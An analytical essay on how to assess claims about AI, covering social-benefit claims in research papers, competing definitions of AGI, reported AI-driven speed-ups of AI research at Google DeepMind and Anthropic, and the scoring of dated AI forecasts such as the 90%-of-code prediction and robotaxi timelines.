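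In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) use "social claims" to mean statements about a method's potential benefits to society or what it will enable people to do. They argue that machine-learning researchers should state these claims openly and defend them. The evidence for them is usually a score on a standard set of test data. For example, researchers described one facial recognition model as "closely approaching human-level performance", and American police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error. Kou and colleagues leave it to future work to trace how a claim in a paper leads to a particular harm, so the example illustrates their concern but doesn't prove it.

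Kou and colleagues argue that researchers can do some of the work of addressing social questions without doing all of it. Some researchers would object that this work isn't their job and that having to do it would limit free inquiry. In reply, Kou and colleagues also cite the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who objected that clinical trials excluded too many kinds of patients. In response, scientists developed trials closer to ordinary medical practice while keeping the stricter kind, which gave them more methods than before.

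A simpler proposal is to delete the claims. Kou and colleagues think this would fail, because funders and universities reward useful research and readers will assume a benefit even if the paper doesn't mention one. They respond to the objection that defending the claims is too hard by saying that nobody has seriously tried to work out how. For over thirty years, one conference on applied AI has in fact asked for measurable benefits from working systems.

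A stronger reply is that Hinton, an expert on neural networks, was wrong when he gave advice about hospitals. If conferences made every author defend a social benefit, many more people would make confident claims outside their expertise, and the reviewers would know no more about hospitals than the authors. Good evidence of benefit can also require a trial with 100,000 women and years of follow-up, which nobody can demand of a paper that introduces a model. On this view, engineers should report how accurate their software is and leave it to the people who run trials to assess the benefits.

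That is a good argument against requiring researchers to make social claims, but not against requiring them to defend the ones they choose to publish. An author who writes that a model will relieve overworked radiologists has gone beyond engineering. She can delete the sentence or say which work the model would take over, in what kind of hospital, and what result would show that she was wrong. Readers may still infer a benefit from a paper that claims none, as Kou and colleagues warn, but it seems unfair to hold an author responsible for everything a reader infers. Microsoft could meet this standard before the Boston results are in by stating how much sooner it expects patients there to get a correct diagnosis and how many additional tests it would consider too many.

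## How can claims about artificial general intelligence be assessed?

Promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much harder to specify than what Microsoft expects of MAI-DxO in Boston, where the system has a job in a particular hospital and somebody can check the patients' diagnoses. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help scientists make discoveries. An assessor applying the method of Lucivero and colleagues to that promise would not know which laboratory to visit or whose working day to describe.

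The meaning of AGI also shifts. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, calls AGI the lab's long-term aim, but that its exact definition is still unsettled. Without an agreed definition, a company can claim to have achieved AGI when it is convenient.

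### The same system under four definitions

In 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) presents this definition alongside Google's, which describes AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain". Google's definition is a poor test because a program can have that aim without achieving it.

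Belsunces Gonçalves uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that could perform any intellectual function a human can. At the other extreme, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that large language models already were AGI. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which can be checked in financial accounts but has little to do with intelligence.

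Suppose one system proves hard theorems but needs people to guide most of its other work, while a second does all intellectual work without help and its maker offers it for free.

| Definition of AGI | The theorem prover | The free system |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models already qualify (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Passes, if it is one | Passes, if it is one |
| Can do any intellectual task a person can | Fails | Passes |
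| Autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Fails | Probably passes, though it can't lay bricks |
| Earns $100 billion in profits (reported) | Passes, if enough people pay for it | Fails |

At the end of 2026, the best models were roughly at the level of the theorem prover. Two honest people could therefore agree on everything the models could do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. An assessor should ask the person making the claim to define AGI before arguing about dates, and record the definition in case it later changes.

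### What the critics studied

Several critics think this vagueness is useful to the companies. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Hype about a product usually ends when the product disappoints people, but deep hype can last much longer because its promises are about an undefined future and almost nobody can check them.

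Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in statements and documents from people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be for, when it will come and what it will earn. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. On this account, investors can disagree about all nine and still put money into the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up.

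This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical, and its quotations illustrate the argument without testing it. OpenAI also had a very popular product, which may have attracted investors more than the vagueness of its mission did. The paper also misdates an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, when it actually came out in March. The error matters a little because the argument is about how such events influence one another.

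Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, took a narrower body of material and read it more closely. It consists of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The method, critical discourse analysis, examines how the wording of a text presents the world and who has authority in it. Barkett found four moves in both essays:

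- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then projects the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age".
- The writer admits a risk and quickly returns to the benefits.
- The company seems necessary to the future, although the essay hardly mentions its customers, revenue or competitors.

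Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects the position their companies share. But Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which could also explain some of the similarity. Two essays are not enough to separate what is peculiar to AGI companies from what any chief executive writes about the future. Essays by the heads of fusion or biotechnology companies would have made a useful comparison.

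The third move raises the same problem as the fertility chip. If admitting a risk counts as rhetoric, a speaker can't gain credit for candour. Barkett addresses this by asking whether the admission narrows the claims that follow, and concludes that Amodei's didn't. That seems too harsh, because Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world. His main guess is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years, but doesn't forecast it.

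*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines single words rather than the whole essays Barkett looked at. It draws on the philosophy of language to discuss terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. The paper calls it "glosslighting" when a speaker benefits from the everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical one if challenged. One of its examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. That paper left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning".

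For LaCroix and colleagues, foreseeable misunderstanding and an incentive to use the word are enough, even without an intention to deceive. They therefore don't have to guess at motives, but they still need evidence of how people understand the words. Physicists also give a familiar word a narrow meaning when they say that a man pushing against a wall does no work, and no one seems to be much misled. A survey could show whether "reasoning" misleads people more.

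The term AGI could be used in this way. A company that reached the profit benchmark could announce that it had achieved AGI. The public would take this to mean a machine that can do anything, and the company could defend itself by pointing to the contract.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as lacking "technical feasibility" and cited researchers who thought current methods could never achieve it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

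AI has also taken on longer pieces of ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These results count against applying Lucivero and colleagues' conclusion that feasibility claims are usually too bold without adjusting it for the technology. An assessor who relied on it in 2025 would have discounted any suggestion that AI would soon settle a famous open problem. Amodei's essay had listed proving unsolved theorems among the things powerful AI could do, and on that point he was more accurate than the people who thought the methods were a dead end. The assessor would also have been comparing AI with medical devices, when the right comparison was computing,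 where forecasts have a much better record.

The proof is still not evidence that AGI, as OpenAI defines it, has arrived. A model that works in Lean can try something, learn within moments whether it is valid, and try again. A teacher planning a lesson or a lawyer advising on a divorce has no comparable way to check their work. Even within AI research, OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

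The critics' points about use, benefit and power mostly still hold. We can't tell from a proof about prime numbers whether hospitals or schools will use AI well, or who will gain if they do. Barkett observes that both essays present people in poorer countries as beneficiaries with no part in deciding what the future should be, and that criticism still applies. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Those left out have lost more than they would have if AI had turned out to be weak, because a powerful technology affects them more.

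The critics of AGI companies argue that a few executives are making decisions for everybody else, but they made this argument harder to see by attaching it to doubts about the technology. If the product works, they have to give up the objection that it is a fiction, but they can still object to how the decisions are made.

The criticism of language needs more revision. The word "reasoning" may still give people the wrong idea of how a model works, or lead them to trust it with a tax return because it can prove theorems. But LaCroix and colleagues also treat such words as hype insofar as they exaggerate what the systems can do, and that criticism no longer holds, at least for mathematics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly objects that the label "AI" covers protein folding, chess and face matching as if they were one technology. Her warning is useful to readers of the Swedish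 screening trial, because its result for one mammography program is not evidence about chatbots. It applies less well to recent language models, since a single model can now do many different jobs.

### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

Companies' statements about their own progress are the closest thing to evidence on how soon more general systems might arrive, but they need careful reading. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Then on 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent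 gains.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose the lab's index normally rises by 10 points a year, but the easy ideas are running out and without AI it would have risen by only 6 this year. If AI supplied the other 4 points, it was a major factor, but progress was no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the process runs by itself.

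Their statements about causes are harder to reconcile. One of the four models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and in October the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Kavukcuoglu gave AI's help much of the credit for the whole series. Perhaps AI contributed to every model and computing power explains why Argon did unusually well, or perhaps AI helped more with the later models. Outsiders can't tell which, because the phrase "major factor" came without a number.

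The two statements also had different audiences, and each suited its likely readers. People read a safety report partly to find out whether developers are losing control of AI development, and a large speed-up would alarm them. Readers of the *Financial Times* include shareholders in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year and wants them to think the money is well spent.

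According to The News International's account of the safety report, AI did about three-quarters of the work in 91% of code changes in September, up from nearly 44% in April. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. People can quote these figures either to show that AI is building itself or to reassure a regulator. An assessor needs to know how fast the lab would have progressed without AI, which neither figure shows.

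### Twice as fast, on some tasks

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If these estimates are right, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

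METR's estimate of the pace is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The opening sentence of AP's (2026) report on the finding left out the restriction to well-defined tasks and said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. An outside review like this is worth more than a company's own statement, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

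The review did reveal that Anthropic had described the same estimate differently in the public and private versions of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning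 threshold.

### Will the speed-up spread?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects much faster change. He reads METR's assessment as showing that AI research is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

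In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

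*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test that supports the same conclusion. Agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

The disagreement between Mowshowitz and Kapoor and colleagues depends mainly on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to choosing and pursuing good research questions. If it does, METR's figure is an early sign of something much larger. If it doesn't, a company could greatly speed up the checkable parts of its work and then have to wait for its researchers to decide what to do next. The two experiments favour the second view for now, but one used a single comparison technique, and both tested models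 that will soon be out of date. In mathematics, people who inferred lasting limits from current failures made poor predictions. An assessor should perhaps treat 15% as a starting point and see how quickly it rises. That may get more difficult, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

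Kapoor and colleagues have a second reason to expect slower effects: people and organisations take time to change. Even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think analysis should start with this delay and ask whether trials could safely be made faster, a question sceptics often don't reach. They count themselves among the few who take both AI's potential and such bottlenecks seriously.

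This position is flattering to those who hold it, and the essay also announces the research organisation they are founding to pursue it. But it usefully separates the pace of AI research from the pace of medicine. Mowshowitz could be right about the first and Kapoor and colleagues about the second.

### Replacing "AGI is near"

The practical remedy is to ask anyone who says AGI is near for separate claims about tasks, reliability, cost, adoption and benefit. For example, "AI will soon do AI research" could be restated as follows.

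| Claim | What the speaker would have to say | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Agents can invent a training technique as good as a recent human one | So far, at most 15% of the gain in Owen and Bye's test |
| Reliability | They succeed nearly every time, and people can tell when they haven't | Many attempts at the same task |
| Cost | They are cheaper than researchers, including the time spent checking | Computing bills and working hours |
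| Adoption | Laboratories let them run projects without step-by-step guidance | At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed people |
| Benefit | People outside the laboratory are better off | Depends on the benefit: for a new drug, patients' health |

Reliability should be assessed separately because an average score can hide it. Suppose two programs each complete 90 of 100 tasks. The first always fails at the same ten, so its users can learn to do those themselves. The second fails at random, so its users have to check everything. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. Random failures matter more in longer jobs. If a job has ten steps and the second program gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error only about 35% of the time.

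The time spent checking an agent's work also affects how much time the agent saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and she redoes every failure from scratch. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, she spends an average of about 2.1 hours per task, a saving of a little under a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, she spends slightly more than three hours and would do better without the agent. Because the success rate is the same in both cases, a company that reports only that rate has not shown that its agent saves anyone time.

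In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building a product and from getting people to adopt it. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, and Narayanan warns that testing the model doesn't show whether the product is useful. In an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay with the same title, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so one can expect adoption to take time and still expect enormous effects.

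A believer in AGI could object that this list leaves out the main promise, which is a single system that can learn to do almost anything, including jobs nobody thought to list. A table of separate tasks would miss such a system until it was already in wide use. The objection has some merit, because the language models that surprised people did so partly by being good at things their developers had not specifically trained them to do.

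An assessor can test a claim of general intelligence by having an outside group, rather than the company, choose the tasks. The group could draw them at random from the work of many occupations, keep them secret until the test, and include several that appeared only after the developers had finished training the model. Good results on nearly all the tasks would support the claim much better than a spectacular result in one field. The group would have to set the pass mark in advance and publish the failures along with the successes.

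## How have dated predictions about AI turned out?

Most old predictions about AI had no criteria for judging them, so people still argue about whether they came true. A deadline alone doesn't settle the argument. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, a research group and the forecaster himself gave different verdicts on a six-month prediction about computer code.

### How to score a prediction

An assessor can avoid much of this by writing down seven things, the first five of them before looking at what happened.

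1. The exact words, including any "may" or "could".
2. The date on which the forecaster said them.
3. The deadline.
4. The criterion, meaning what would have to be true by then, for whom, and how somebody would measure it.
5. The judge, preferably someone with nothing to gain from the answer.
6. The result at the deadline, which may differ from the result on the day somebody checks.
7. How far off the forecast was.

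The error in a predicted date can be measured in months or years, and the error in a predicted quantity is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers. Probabilities are harder to score, because an event that a forecaster thought 10% likely should still happen one time in ten. But an assessor can compare the probabilities that two forecasters assigned to the outcome that occurred. If one gave it 40% and the other 10%, the first did four times as well by this measure.

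People disagree most about the criterion for judging a prediction. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) advise reducing a prediction to its most reasonable checkable version. They warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim or weakening one's own to make it safer.

Naming a judge can help when nobody agrees on a criterion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts in the field put the chance at 9%, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 1%. The question is sure to get an answer, but the forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

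### Ninety per cent of which code?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which set a final deadline of 10 September (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code, a prediction that no outcome could prove wrong because of the word "may".

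Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, what counted as code or who would measure it. About seven months after his prediction, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to score it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, charitably assuming that he meant Anthropic's own code. For the rest of the industry, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure and a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar.

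| Possible meaning of "the code" | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added to Anthropic's shared code | Roughly 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research's estimate) | Missed |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| New code at Google | 75% in April 2026 | Missed |
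| All professional code | Respondents to Sonar's survey estimated that AI wrote or significantly assisted 42% of theirs in 2025 | Probably missed, but nobody has measured it |

Whether Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic can depend on whether one looks at the company's average or its best teams. In September 2025 ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast hadn't come true. In October Amodei told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast a year after saving it in expectation of a laugh, but said that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then.

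On the most natural reading, Amodei's forecast failed, because Anthropic was well short of 90% at the deadline. It didn't miss by much. Redwood Research took his best guess to be about four and a half months and expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months. That is an error of roughly 5 to 10 months, compared with three years for Philips's blood test.

Amodei later called his own measure "a very weak criterion" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He complained that people had thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers. That is a fair complaint, since he had said in the same 2025 answer as his prediction that programmers would still have to decide what to build. But he chose the measure, and listeners could hardly have known how little it meant. Redwood Research guessed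 that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Scoring predictions can also discourage people from making specific ones. Redwood Research worried that its criticism would lead executives to avoid specific forecasts, and promised to praise executives who made them.

### Nine forecasts

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result | How far off |
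|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can | 1985 | Missed | More than 40 years, and still not true |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer will beat the best chess players | 2000 | Met in 1997 | In time |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | A computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | About 2097 | Happened in 2016 | About 80 years too slow |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have robotaxis "next year" | End of 2020 | Missed | Four and a half years to a small, supervised service |
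| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Experts in the field gave it 8.6% |
| Terence Tao, 2024 | Problems in the FrontierMath test will resist AI "for several years at least" | 2027, if "several" means three | AI had solved harder ones by September 2026 | At least a year too slow |
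| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Perhaps 5 to 10 months |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | On time |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due | |

### Simon's machines and Lighthill's report

Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 with his colleague Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted the same event in 1990, but he could extrapolate from decades of improvement in chess programs, while Simon and Newell had almost none to draw on.

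Simon's 1965 forecast was much broader, and funders judged the field well before the forecast's 1985 deadline. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He argued that methods that worked on simplified problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows too fast. The British government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities.

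Lighthill was largely right about the programs of his day. But the cuts made it harder for researchers to find better methods, so the later lack of progress in Britain is not independent evidence that he was right about the field. The cuts had causes besides Simon's forecast. Many researchers had made bold promises, and American agencies reduced their funding in the same years partly because they wanted research with more direct military uses.

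### Robotaxis

At a Tesla event in April 2019, Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year." He expected more than a million. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no cars carrying paying passengers without a driver, and owners could not send theirs out to earn money. Musk could reply that he was counting cars with the necessary hardware, which a software update would turn into robotaxis. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch over the car.

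Musk would have been right if he hadn't specified Tesla. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company now provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's plans were also too optimistic. In 2018 it announced that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of that.

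Waymo calculates that its cars, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software and cars keep changing, which means many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

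On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

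The ban doesn't contradict the safety figures. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. A robotaxi can be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle roadworks dangerously. Anyone who forecasts that robotaxis will be safer than human drivers should therefore say on which roads. They should also define "driverless", since Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel but can get help from remote staff.

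### OpenAI's research intern

Altman's post of October 2025, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, set internal goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models), and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", so he was not quite making a forecast, but many people will have planned around his dates.

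On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the intern goal had been met "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition wasn't in Altman's post, and it doesn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The claim is believable by this definition, but weaker if "automated" means working without help. OpenAI disclosed that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of such tasks unaided in October, up from 13% in March. The unaided rate for tasks of a few days was presumably lower. Human interns also need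 help, so OpenAI's choice of the word "intern" made the goal easier to meet.

There is still time to agree on what OpenAI's 2028 goal means. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, understood it as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", which could mean anything from approving each step to reading the final paper. A fair test might have outside scientists choose twenty research questions and give the system and a human team the same computing budget. Other scientists would then judge the results without knowing which came from the system.

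### Sceptics who were too slow

A few months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it "may" take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and the programs of 1997 played it badly. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. Hut had said only "may", so he, like Amodei, can say that he never claimed to be certain.

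The mathematician Terence Tao commented on sample problems from FrontierMath, a test that the research group Epoch AI introduced in 2024. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5% on it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The revision means the two scores aren't perfectly comparable, but it can't account for most of a rise that large.

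Extrapolating from a slow start can be misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, leading many to expect years of slow progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. The problems in a test often require similar skills, so a model that acquires a missing skill may suddenly solve many of them. Extrapolation worked for Kurzweil because chess ratings had risen fairly steadily for decades.

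### Scoring whole groups of forecasters

People can find individual forecasts to support almost any view, so it is better to score everyone who answered the same question. In the best-known early attempt, which did not quite do this, Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among the dated predictions, 21 of the 62 they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others put it 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

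That conclusion came from a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. In a corrected comparison, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

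Their other findings don't depend on that column. The predictions often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong. But most were not yet due in 2012, so the study measured disagreement more than accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes hard work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved" because it had been open for so long. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later.

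The 2022 tournament provides better evidence. It had 169 participants, and by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. On four questions about AI, participants gave these chances to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
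| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. But the four outcomes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them. The errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

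In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2023 the superforecasters in his contests were furthest off, while Steinhardt and a public forecasting site did best. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, so it isn't clear whose predictions to trust.

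Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore don't seem to have been too cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

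A newer panel shows that a forecast can correctly call an event likely and still miss its timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about a year later. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so most of them would have been surprised to see a proof so soon.

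### More code, the same share of profits

All these panel questions concern what AI can do, and whether anyone gains from it has to be forecast separately. On GitHub, where programmers share and store code, AI agents started more than 40% of proposed code changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Yet McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%.

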